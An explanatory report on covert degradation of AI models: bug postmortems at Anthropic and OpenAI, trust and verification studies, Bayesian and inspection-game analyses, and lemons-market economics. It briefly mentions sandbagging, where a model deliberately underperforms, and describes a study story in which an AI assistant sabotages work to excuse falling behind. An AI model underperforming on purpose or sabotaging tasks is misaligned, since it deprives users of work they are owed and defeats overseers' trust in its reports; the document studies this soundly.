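
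Anthropic's code reviews and automated tests had also missed the reasoning bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, many of whom used a different build from customers. Once engineers were looking, they took over a week to find the cause.

The users were right that the product had got worse, but the postmortem did not confirm everything they had said. Laurenzo dated the decline from February, before any of the three changes, so the decline in February may have come from the new way of deciding how long to think, the hidden reasoning or something else. The postmortem also did not support the theory about computing power, although only Anthropic could check that. The company's first explanation was incomplete too. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of two weeks of sloppy work with effort set to the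 maximum, which the reasoning bug might explain but a lower default could not.

### How often have such suspicions been right?

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become erratic, and many suspected deliberate throttling. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the cause was three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a different version. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August, and the share rose to a peak of 16% on 31 August after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Customers who used the model through Google were almost never affected.

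The other two bugs affected word choice. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes excluded the most likely next word, and could make the same prompt work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Anthropic thanked users in its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

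OpenAI's investigation of its coding tool, Codex, had a less clear result. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a full-time team found no single large cause for that autumn's complaints. It did find several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team missed another fault, which a user traced in January 2026 to a release from 1 October (johnzfitch, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*). For people with certain set-ups, Codex had been discarding settings that their programs needed, and one calculation ran 11 times slower as a result. The fault slowed the programs that Codex ran without affecting the model, but to the people affected it felt as if Codex had got worse.

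Other complaints have never been confirmed. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes one wave of complaints about ChatGPT in late 2023 and two about Claude, in April 2024 and later with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the last case, Anthropic said that it had changed neither the model nor the system that ran it, and that it had investigated and found no widespread problem. One Reddit user was "sick of being gaslit" about it. Fortune (2026) reports that users also described Anthropic's response to complaints in the spring of 2026 as gaslighting, but in that case there was a fault.

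Of these six waves of complaints, two turned out to have substantial causes, one had several small ones, and three remain unconfirmed. This sample is too small and selective to give a rate, since nobody keeps a list of complaints that died out. But all three detailed engineering investigations found real faults, while the unconfirmed cases ended with a denial or no public finding. Widespread, persistent complaints about a product therefore deserve to be taken seriously, even when any one user's evidence is poor. In none of the six cases was there evidence of a deliberate cut to save computing power, though only the companies were in a position to look for it.

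When a model's quality drops by accident, some users may get very poor results for a week while others notice nothing, symptoms may differ between users, and benchmark scores may barely change. A company that secretly cut computation at busy times could produce much the same pattern. Users who pool their reports can sometimes establish that a product has got worse, but they usually have to rely on the company to explain why.

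## How does the discovery change trust and reliance?

Users who discover a hidden limit have two reasons to trust the provider less. Their answers were worse than they might have been, and the company concealed it. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman's 1995 model of trust helps separate these reasons. It holds that people decide whether to trust someone by judging his ability, benevolence (whether he means well by them) and integrity (whether he keeps to principles they accept, such as honesty). A surgeon whose hands shake lacks ability, while a skilled surgeon who recommends needless operations for the fee lacks benevolence and integrity.

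An ordinary wrong answer makes users doubt a model's ability, but discovering a hidden limit also raises doubts about honesty, because someone chose to let them believe they were getting the model's best work. Many users took the undiscovered bug in Claude Code for dishonesty, though it was a failure of ability.

Doubts about a company's honesty can also turn into doubts about its model's ability. Users judge a model partly by what its maker publishes, including benchmark scores, release notes and estimates such as Anthropic's 0.03%. Someone who stops believing the company has less evidence that the model is good, even if its answers have not changed. But this doesn't always happen. Nathan Lambert still regarded Fable 5 as the world's best model when he said he could not trust it in his own field. He doubted that Anthropic would let him use its full ability.

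### What one bad answer means after the discovery

Before users know about covert degradation, they can put a bad answer down to ordinary error. Afterwards, they have to consider another explanation. Suppose that normal requests fail 10% of the time and degraded ones 50% (both numbers are invented), and that a share d of requests is degraded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a failed request was a degraded one:

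P(degraded | failed) = 0.5d / [0.5d + 0.1(1 − d)]

If d is 3%, 300 of every 10,000 requests are degraded and 150 of those fail. Of the 9,700 normal requests, 970 fail. So 150 of the 1,120 failures, or 13%, come from degraded requests. The table shows the same calculation for Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% and for the 30% that a heavily affected organisation might have faced.

| Share of requests degraded | Requests that fail | Failed requests that were degraded | Successful requests that were degraded |
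|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 10.01% | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 11.2% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 22% | 68% | 19% |

Some of the degraded requests would have failed anyway. If that share is a tenth, degradation caused only four-fifths of their failures, and the probabilities that it was the cause drop to 0.12%, 11% and 55%.

When the provider weakens 3% of requests, the overall failure rate rises by only about one percentage point. A single user would not notice the increase, but once she learns of the weakening, she has reason to suspect more than one failure in ten. At 30%, she also has reason to doubt the good answers, since nearly a fifth of them come from weakened requests and might otherwise have been better.

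The company's honesty matters most here because users don't know d. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that Anthropic's 0.03% applies to her and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure for her work is 30%. Her average estimate is about 3%. When an answer fails, she should therefore put the chance that it was degraded at 13.5%, about ninety times the chance she would assign if she fully believed the company. Ordinary mistakes that she would once have dismissed now also count as evidence against the company. One failure should raise her belief in the 30% figure from 10% to about 20%, and a second in a row should raise it to about 35%.

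A long record could reassure her. If 10 of her next 100 requests failed, as expected with almost no degradation, the probability she assigns to the 30% figure should drop from 35% to about 0.4%. But this works only if she knows that 10% of normal requests fail, and users of Fable 5 had no clean record from which to learn that.

### What people do when they learn of a hidden aim

No published experiment seems to have measured how much people keep using an assistant after being told that it secretly held back its best work. A direct test would show several groups the same errors, give each group a different explanation (an ordinary mistake, an undiscovered bug, a secret limit, or an announced limit), and count how often each group gave the assistant more work. The closest experiments either reveal a different hidden aim or show people errors that involve no concealment.

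Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, reported an experiment with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions, without disclosing this. One group of 250 people had no warning. They exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot, rated its advice from 1 to 7, learned that it had been steering them, and rated the advice again. Their average ratings fell from 4.91 to 3.93 for accuracy and from 4.74 to 4.09 for helpfulness. Their agreement that they planned to act on at least some of the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63.

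Participants only stated their intentions, and nobody checked what they did later. The experiment also had no unslanted chatbot for comparison, so some of the fall may come from second thoughts, or from participants giving the answers the researchers seemed to want. Participants also had good reason to think less of the advice because it was slanted, whereas a weakened model's answer may be sound even if it isn't the best available.

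The other 238 people saw warnings during the conversation that named the chatbot's tactics and possible motives. Compared with the group that had no warnings, they rated it much lower for being ethical (2.81 against 4.59) and less sharply lower for being capable (4.09 against 5.09). Their behaviour was milder than their ratings. In 40.5% of their messages they simply carried on without any resistance, and in only 4.6% did they challenge the chatbot's motives. (The count includes messages sent before the first warning, so it overstates how passive they were afterwards.)

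In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) observed a real but small choice. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book using either a search page or a chatbot, and secretly made a fifth of the books sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% on the search page. Participants could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and 30% to 39% kept it across the versions of the experiment. Finally, the researchers explained the sponsorship and offered the same choice again.

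Among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first decided to keep it. The share barely changed in the search group, so asking people twice does not explain the fall.

The share fell by the same five points among participants who had been warned beforehand and had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout, which is evidence against secrecy as the cause of the drop. Participants may have reacted to hearing the chatbot's purpose spelled out, whether or not it had been secret. The choice also concerned a single book, so it does not show whether anyone would have stopped using the chatbot.

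### What people do when they see errors

A covertly weakened answer usually sounds as confident as a good one. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied confident errors with a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a stated confidence level. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. For some participants, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had high stated confidence. Afterward, this group bet about 5 cents on average, while people who saw no such run bet 7 cents.

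One confident error had no clear effect on later bets, but three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents. At least 25 questions later, people who had seen five errors still bet less than those who had seen none (5.3 cents against 6.8 cents), even though they had relearned to tell when the system was right almost as well as the others (90% of the time against 92%).

Sessions in the experiment lasted less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether distrust lasts for weeks, though it is often cited as evidence that trust recovers slowly. It also predates most people's everyday experience with chatbots, and it involved no deceit that participants could discover.

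*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) suggests that people forgive machines less readily than humans. In its five studies, people forecast outcomes such as how well business students had done, then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would determine their bonus. In the four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it outperformed the humans in each study. In the first study, people who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

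Across the five studies, people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in some earlier studies, so they repeated one of the five with 1,036 people, and the original result held. The finding may still carry over only partly to a programmer deciding whether to keep using Claude. Their participants had to choose the model or the human for a whole round of forecasts, while a chatbot user can edit an answer or accept part of it. That difference matters because in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

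People don't always prefer a human source. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions, varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and found no sign of aversion to the algorithm's answers. This limits the general idea that people dislike algorithms, but it doesn't contradict the 2015 result, which was about watching an algorithm fail.

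The most relevant recent evidence on errors comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for particular answers to science and logic questions that it could answer correctly. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed four questions with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, the assistant argued against each student's initial answer. Students whose assistant had always been right switched to its answer 95% of the time, and those whose assistant had always been wrong still switched 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

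After the unreliable assistant failed on all of the first four questions, students relied on it much less but did not stop entirely. Over those questions, the rate at which it changed their minds fell from 56% to 35%. The rate rose again on the fifth, probably because the researchers had picked a question on which the student felt unsure. People may stop listening to a discredited assistant when they have their own opinion but go back to it when they don't, which is also when they are least able to notice a weakened answer.

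Reliance depended on feedback. Without it, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that was always right. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. People who cannot check the answers may therefore not change their reliance at all until someone else reveals the problem.

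### Why trust ratings are a poor guide to use

People generally accept fewer of an AI assistant's answers when their trust in those answers falls. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between how much people trusted an assistant before a decision and how often they switched to its recommendation. Those figures pool all users in a task, which smooths out individual differences and tends to make correlations look stronger. In the first experiment, however, most students with the unreliable assistant took its advice on the last question, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

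The kind of trust may explain part of the disagreement. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people decided whether to approve something, discussed it with an AI system and decided again. Of the dimensions of trust measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted whether people relied on it. The link was modest and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), so the finding needs to be replicated. But it fits Smith and colleagues' results, in which warnings lowered people's intention to follow the chatbot's advice about as much as their view of its capability, and much less than their view of its ethics.

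If this holds more widely, a company caught hiding a limit can lose a lot of goodwill but not much usage, as long as people still think its model is good. Usage should fall more when the discovery makes people doubt the model's answers, which is most likely for people like Lambert, whose own work was the target.

Trust ratings alone can also miss a real change. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warned people about risks while they used chatbots. The average trust rating hardly changed, and 32 of the 45 participants gave the same rating as before. Yet 19 of those 32 said afterwards that they had become more cautious or critical.

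Others recognise a problem and carry on because they see no alternative. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) found this fatalism among people who looked at car screens designed to extract personal data. Many wanted fairer designs but did not expect to change their own settings, and one said that manufacturers "always get their way". People can switch AI models more easily than they can replace the software in a car's dashboard, unless their employer chooses the model or no rival is good enough.

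### Does distrust spread?

Distrust spreads to other tasks, but it is weaker there. In another version of their betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and mathematics questions and put the confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents in the other. If users of Fable 5 reacted like this, a limit on its help with building language models would have made them somewhat warier of its help with unrelated tasks, such as filling in a tax form, even though Anthropic said the limit did not affect those tasks. This wariness would not have been irrational, since users had only Anthropic's statement to tell them where the limit ended.

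There is better evidence that one AI's misconduct changes people's moral judgments of other AI systems than that it changes their use of them. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) uses a story that comes closer to sandbagging than anything else in these experiments. An assistant called Ezal deliberately installs malicious software at work to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Some of the 684 participants in the second study read that Ezal was an AI, and others that Ezal was human. A comparison group read about an Ezal who simply did the job.

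The sabotage raised people's expectation that the AI Ezal would act immorally from 2.38 to 5.17 on a 1-to-7 scale. It also raised this expectation for AIs in general, from 2.51 to 3.61, so about 40% of the effect carried over to systems that had done nothing. When Ezal was human, people thought no worse of humans in general. In the first study, which asked about chatbot assistants and human personal assistants instead of all AIs and all humans, the bad impression spread to the group in both cases. People seem to generalise within any group whose members they see as alike, and they see AIs as very alike.

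Manoli and colleagues describe a similar result from 13 experiments by Longoni and her co-authors. One algorithm's mistake in handling welfare claims damaged people's view of other algorithms more than one official's mistake damaged their view of other officials. These results don't show that people would use other AI systems less, because the participants were reacting to short stories about systems they did not depend on.

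People who learned of the manipulative chatbot only afterwards also thought a little worse of AI assistants in general, though their view of how useful assistants are hardly changed. Their agreement that assistants are honest about their aims fell from 5.03 before the study to 4.52 after the reveal. Agreement that assistants give useful, competent advice fell from 5.26 to 5.04, and willingness to act on advice without double-checking fell from 3.29 to 2.99.

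Whether users blame the provider or the model should affect where the distrust goes. Studies that Manoli and colleagues review suggest that people prefer to blame a company when there is one to blame. They blame service robots less than the firms that deploy them, and in one experiment with 513 people they blamed an AI system less than a corporation for the same harmful decision. (Self-driving cars get more blame than human drivers, but there the comparison is with another driver, not with the manufacturer.)

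A company that sets a hidden limit on one model could do the same to any of its products, so it would be reasonable to distrust its other models too. A customer who left Fable 5 for Opus 4.8 because of the secrecy would still have been relying on Anthropic. With sandbagging, the provider may itself have been deceived, and the doubt should extend to any model trained in a similar way, including competitors' models, which would leave a worried user with fewer alternatives. These are arguments about what users should do, and no experiment has yet compared the two cases.

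Users may also get the cause wrong. At the end of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had used the consistently wrong assistant rated two explanations for its errors on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 5.7 to honest mistakes and 5.9 to the true explanation, which was that the assistant had been deliberately instructed to mislead them. So they recognised that the assistant was unreliable but could not tell why.

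## How much checking is worth doing, and how much do people do?

People who cannot tell why an answer was bad can still decide whether to check the next one. An extra check is worth making when

chance of a failure that the check would catch × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that degradation raises the chance of failure by 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50% as in the earlier example, and that a check catches half of all failures. A missed failure costs $500 and a check costs $2. (These numbers are invented too.) If a share d of requests is degraded, one check prevents an average loss from degradation of

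d × 0.4 × 0.5 × $500 = $100 × d

The check therefore pays for itself once d reaches 2%. The $2 check saves the user 3 cents at Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, and $30 at the 30% that a heavily affected organisation might have faced.

The break-even point falls as the potential loss rises. For someone who would lose only $50 from a missed failure, checking is not worthwhile until 20% of requests are degraded. For a laboratory that would lose $50,000 on a failed training run, it is worthwhile at 0.02%, so the $2 would be worth spending even at Anthropic's own figure.

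### Ordinary errors and second-best answers

Ordinary errors often justify checking by themselves. In the example, 10% of normal requests fail, so the same check prevents an average loss of $25 (0.1 × 0.5 × $500) even without degradation. The user should have been making it before she heard about any hidden limit. Learning of the limit should change her decision only about further checks that were not quite worth their cost. Suppose a second check costs $15 and catches half of the failures that the first one misses. Without degradation it saves $12.50, so she should skip it, but it becomes worthwhile once more than 5% of requests are degraded.

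Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of good answers and each rejection costs $20 in repeated work, false alarms add about 90 cents to the average cost of a check. The degradation needed to justify the $2 check on its own then rises from 2% to about 2.9%.

This analysis assumes that a check can reveal a bad answer. An answer that works but is worse than the best available will pass any test of whether it works. An engineer who gets a new training method from a model can confirm that it saves 10% of the time, but to look for a better one she has to give the same request to another model. If the second model finds a method that saves 20%, she can use that one instead. If it finds one that saves 8%, she has learned almost nothing, because the first model may still have held back. This check works worst for users of the strongest model, because they have no equally capable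 model to compare it with.

### The inspection game

The rule treats d as fixed, but a provider that degrades answers on purpose may do it less if users check more. Economists and sociologists study this problem with the inspection game, in which the players are usually police and criminals. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) sets out a simple version that also fits a provider who may degrade an answer and a user who may check it. Each chooses without knowing what the other has done.

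| | User checks | User does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider degrades** | provider g − p, user r − k | provider g, user 0 |
| **Provider does not degrade** | provider 0, user −k | provider 0, user 0 |

Here g is what the provider gains by degrading an answer, p is the provider's penalty if a user catches it, k is what the user gives up to check an answer, and r is what the user gains by catching a degraded one. The penalty is larger than the provider's gain (p > g), and the user gains more by catching a degraded answer than they give up by checking (r > k).

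No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the provider always degrades, the user should always check, and then the provider should stop degrading. Once it stops, the user should stop checking, and the provider can start again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

Let x be the probability that the provider degrades and y the probability that the user checks. A check gains the user r with probability x and always costs k, so she is indifferent when xr − k = 0. Degrading gains the provider g and costs it p with probability y, so it is indifferent when g − yp = 0. The equilibrium is therefore

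x = k/r and y = g/p

If a check costs $2, as before, and we ignore ordinary errors, r is $100 and x is 2%. x equals the break-even share because checking would become worthwhile if the provider degraded more than 2% of answers. If the provider also saves 5 cents on each degraded answer and loses $1 when a user checks one, y is 5%.

If the penalty doubles to $2, checking falls to 2.5% and degradation stays at 2%. Fewer checks are now enough to deter the provider, so users check less until degrading is tempting again. If the cost of a check halves to $1, degradation falls to 1% and checking stays at 5%, because checking is now worthwhile for users even when cheating is less common. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, in which a change in one side's incentives alters only the other side's behaviour.

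People do not follow the theory that closely. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of the game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. Given the payoffs, the theory predicted that half of the potential thieves would steal whether the penalty was light or heavy, and that the heavier penalty would reduce inspections from 83% to 20%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The threat of large refunds or fines might therefore reduce degradation after all, because neither side calculates as carefully as the model assumes.

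Theory can produce a similar result if people learn by copying whoever is doing well. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates this process. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles until chance pushes a finite population to one extreme. Heavy penalties and penalties barely larger than the gain from crime both make crime more likely to die out, while those in between work worst. Penalties make no difference when inspectors are very rare, but AI services have the opposite imbalance, with a few providers serving millions of users.

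### Where the game fits AI services badly

The game assumes that a check reveals what the provider did, but a user's check reveals at most that an answer was bad, which could be due to an ordinary error. This uncertainty also weakens penalties. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), people acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain. Nobody might be willing to impose a very large fine for covert degradation.

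Checking also deters degradation only when the provider chooses to degrade the model. A company gains nothing from a bug it has not found, so checking cannot deter the company, although it may help find the bug. With sandbagging, the model degrades its own performance, but the penalty falls on the company. A dishonest reseller that can recognise audit questions will answer those honestly and cheat on the rest, which breaks the assumption that it decides without knowing whether anyone is checking.

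Users also decide separately whether to check. When one customer exposes a hidden limit, all the others benefit, so each has a reason to leave the checking to someone else. Users as a group should therefore check less than would be best for them.

The best joint outcome is an honest provider and a user who never checks. Repeated dealings can help bring this about, because a provider that values future business has some reason to stay honest. A large customer can also commit itself to checking. *Recursive Inspection Games*, a 2014 analysis of inspections spread over many periods, finds that if the inspector can commit to an inspection strategy, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. In the example, if the firm credibly promised to check a random 6% of its requests, each degraded answer would save the provider 5 cents but cost it 6 cents on average. The firm would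 spend an average of 12 cents per request on checking. Without the promise, 2% degradation would cost it an average of $4 per request (0.02 × 0.4 × $500). However, it is difficult for the firm to keep checking once every check comes back clean.

### How many people say they check?

Surveys give very different answers, partly because they ask different questions. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its *2026 State of Code Developer Survey*. Of these, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it (adding it to a project's shared record). The other 52% include people who check most of the time.

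In an Omni Calculator survey of over 400 engineers and engineering students, nearly nine in ten said they verified AI outputs before relying on them (Allwork.Space, *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It*, 2026). Other workers seem less careful. In a poll of over 1,000 employed Americans by Resume Now, which makes an AI résumé builder, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it (CPA Practice Advisor, *AI Slop Survey*, 2026).

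How much people check depends partly on the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of participants said they never verified answers. Others checked material for a university essay but not simple facts or matters of no personal importance, as the decision rule would recommend.

How much people check also depends on who is responsible. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), the share of computing students who reported no verification rose by 25 percentage points, to 33%, when they moved from individual assignments to team projects. The share was 61% on the first team project. Each student may have assumed that a teammate would check, a small-scale version of the inspection game's free-rider problem.

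Checks can also be quite weak. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) found that at most 8% of the students who used AI for an assignment skipped verification, but the most consistently used method was manual reasoning, at 71% to 82%. Thinking an answer through can expose a contradiction, but it is less likely to reveal that a competent answer should have been better.

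In the same Sonar survey, 59% of developers put moderate or substantial effort into checking AI code, and 38% found it more work to review than a colleague's code, according to TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code*. At $60 an hour, the $2 check in the example lasts two minutes, and a 20-minute review costs $20. Degradation alone would justify the longer review only if it affected at least 20% of requests, but the $25 saved on ordinary errors would still cover the cost.

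### What people do when someone counts

People appear to check less in behavioural records than in surveys. Claude Code can prompt users for approval before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the tool presents for approval, so they seem to save their attention for the decisions it is most likely to change.

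Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in a low refusal rate, because it was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check. Even so, if people miss most plainly dangerous commands, they are unlikely to notice an answer that is slightly worse than it should be.

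Experienced users check fewer individual steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without approving any step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Subject experts also let the tool do more between instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert.

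Experts may be at least as careful as novices. When a session ran into trouble, users rated as experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for those rated as novices. This comparison is slightly circular, because the ratings took into account what users asked the tool to verify. An expert may check the result but not the steps. If the model gives weakened help early on, it will have built more work on that help by the time she checks.

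After an error, some people check more and others stop using AI for that task. The interviews in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) include both. One participant took each answer and then went "somewhere else to verify it". Another stopped using AI to find research papers after it repeatedly invented them, because sorting through the inventions would take at least as long as a normal search. Only one person in the sample avoided the technology altogether. Dropping a single task is sensible if the failures are confined to it, but with covert degradation, users may not know which task to drop.

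### Do warnings make people check more?

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on whether people notice an AI system's false statements in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, and find that general warnings about possible errors had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Citing sources worked better, probably because it makes checking easier. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also looked promising, and in one set of experiments they improved error-checking in three fields.

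Most of these studies recorded whether people accepted an answer, but few recorded whether they checked it. A cue that made people accept fewer wrong answers may therefore have made them warier without making them check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measures checking more directly by logging whether participants followed the model's links or searched the web themselves.

The most favourable result for a plain disclaimer comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which 400 Americans answered questions and could revise their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4o, half of which was wrong. A line reminding people to verify the advice helped them follow more of the good advice and less of the bad on logic questions from the law school admission test, but it brought no such improvement on estimation questions.

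The median session lasted under ten minutes, and the researchers expected the effect to fade as people got used to the message. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers with 52 people, lists this kind of habituation as a topic for future work. The closest evidence is the testers' fall from 17% to 5% within a single session, although they were responding to permission requests rather than warnings. A user who learns of a hidden limit may well check carefully that week, but nobody has shown that she would still do so three months later.

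### Does suspicion help people find the bad answers?

A suspicious user rejects more answers, but this helps her only if enough of the rejected answers are bad. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell good advice from bad (discrimination) and how readily they accept advice of any kind (bias). In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos.

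People were poor at telling the AI system's good advice from its bad advice. When it disagreed with their first judgment, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They were already suspicious of it, and their suspicion led them to reject a lot of good advice.

Their figures allow a rough calculation of what more suspicion would do. In every 1,000 cases, the AI system correctly disagreed with the person in about 210 and wrongly disagreed in about 130. If people became wary enough to halve their acceptance of wrong advice, from 20% to 10%, but got no better at telling right advice from wrong, then under the standard model their acceptance of right advice would fall from 34% to about 20%.

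| Per 1,000 cases | Before | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 26 | 13 |
| Right advice accepted | 71 | 41 |

The extra suspicion helps users avoid 13 mistakes but makes them miss 30 corrections. If a mistake and a missed correction are equally bad, the suspicion is worthwhile only when the AI system is wrong in more than about 59% of disagreements, compared with 38% here.

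But the costs are often unequal. A programmer who rejects good code may lose $20 of time, while accepting bad code may cost her $500. At those rates, the 13 avoided mistakes save her $6,500 and the 30 wrongly rejected answers cost her $600, so she is right to be suspicious even though she is bad at telling good code from bad. For someone asking about a medical symptom, rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice.

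*To Rely or Not to Rely?* found tentative evidence of the same trade-off. On the logic questions, highlighting the uncertain words in the model's output, or making people work out its answer from hints, helped them resist bad advice. Both methods also tended to make people reject good advice more often, though this effect was not statistically significant.

Getting an independent judgment works better than examining the AI system's answer more closely. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the AI system answer separately, and a second person who has seen neither answer settles any disagreement. The procedure was right 4.5 percentage points more often than people who simply received the AI system's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

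The procedure's advantage depends on the AI system usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. The procedure did 10.4 points better than giving people the advice when the AI system was right, and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. If those differences held at other accuracy levels, the advantage would disappear once the AI system was right less than about 53% of the time. The degraded requests in the example succeed only 50% of the time, so this kind of second opinion would help least with degraded answers, where it is most needed.

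## What does the theory of markets with hidden quality predict?

Buyers who can't tell which answers are bad can still pay less for every answer. This hurts honest providers as well as dishonest ones, and if the discount is large enough, the honest ones may stop selling. Akerlof (1970) described this process in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars. An owner knows whether her car is a lemon (a bad car), but buyers know only how common lemons are. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, and many owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low.

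### How hidden quality can drive out honest sellers

Imagine that a full-quality AI model is worth $100 a month to a customer and costs $60 to supply, while a covertly degraded one is worth $40 and costs $20. (All the prices and costs in these examples are invented.) If a share s of providers degrade their models and customers cannot tell which, the most a customer will pay is

100(1 − s) + 40s = 100 − 60s

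Once s passes two thirds, customers will pay less than $60 and honest providers leave. This process, which economists call adverse selection, leaves only degraded models, for which customers pay at most $40.

The price depends on what customers believe s is, even if they are wrong. A scandal that raises the believed share from 5% to 30% lowers the most they will pay from $97 to $82. The market survives, but an honest provider that was charging the maximum loses $15 of its $37 monthly margin on each customer because of what other companies did.

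The damage can spread further if honest providers have different costs. Suppose there are ten providers of equal size. Three degrade their models, and the seven honest ones have costs of $60, $65 and so on up to $90. At a price of $82, the two honest providers with the highest costs leave. Three of the remaining eight sell degraded models, so customers will pay only $77.50, and the provider with costs of $80 leaves too. The price then falls to about $74, and the provider with costs of $75 leaves. The process stops at a price of $70, when three honest and three dishonest providers remain. Four honest providers have closed, although each could supply a $100 service for $90 or less.

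In Akerlof's own example, the process ends all trade. The quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars with a quality of p or less, so the average quality is p/2 and the average car is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. Nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of cheated buyers and the loss of the honest trade it drives out.

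A collapse like this is unlikely for the leading AI models, because customers know which company they are buying from. Akerlof discussed several institutions that help buyers, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand lets customers retaliate by buying less from a company that has disappointed them.

### When does reputation keep a provider honest?

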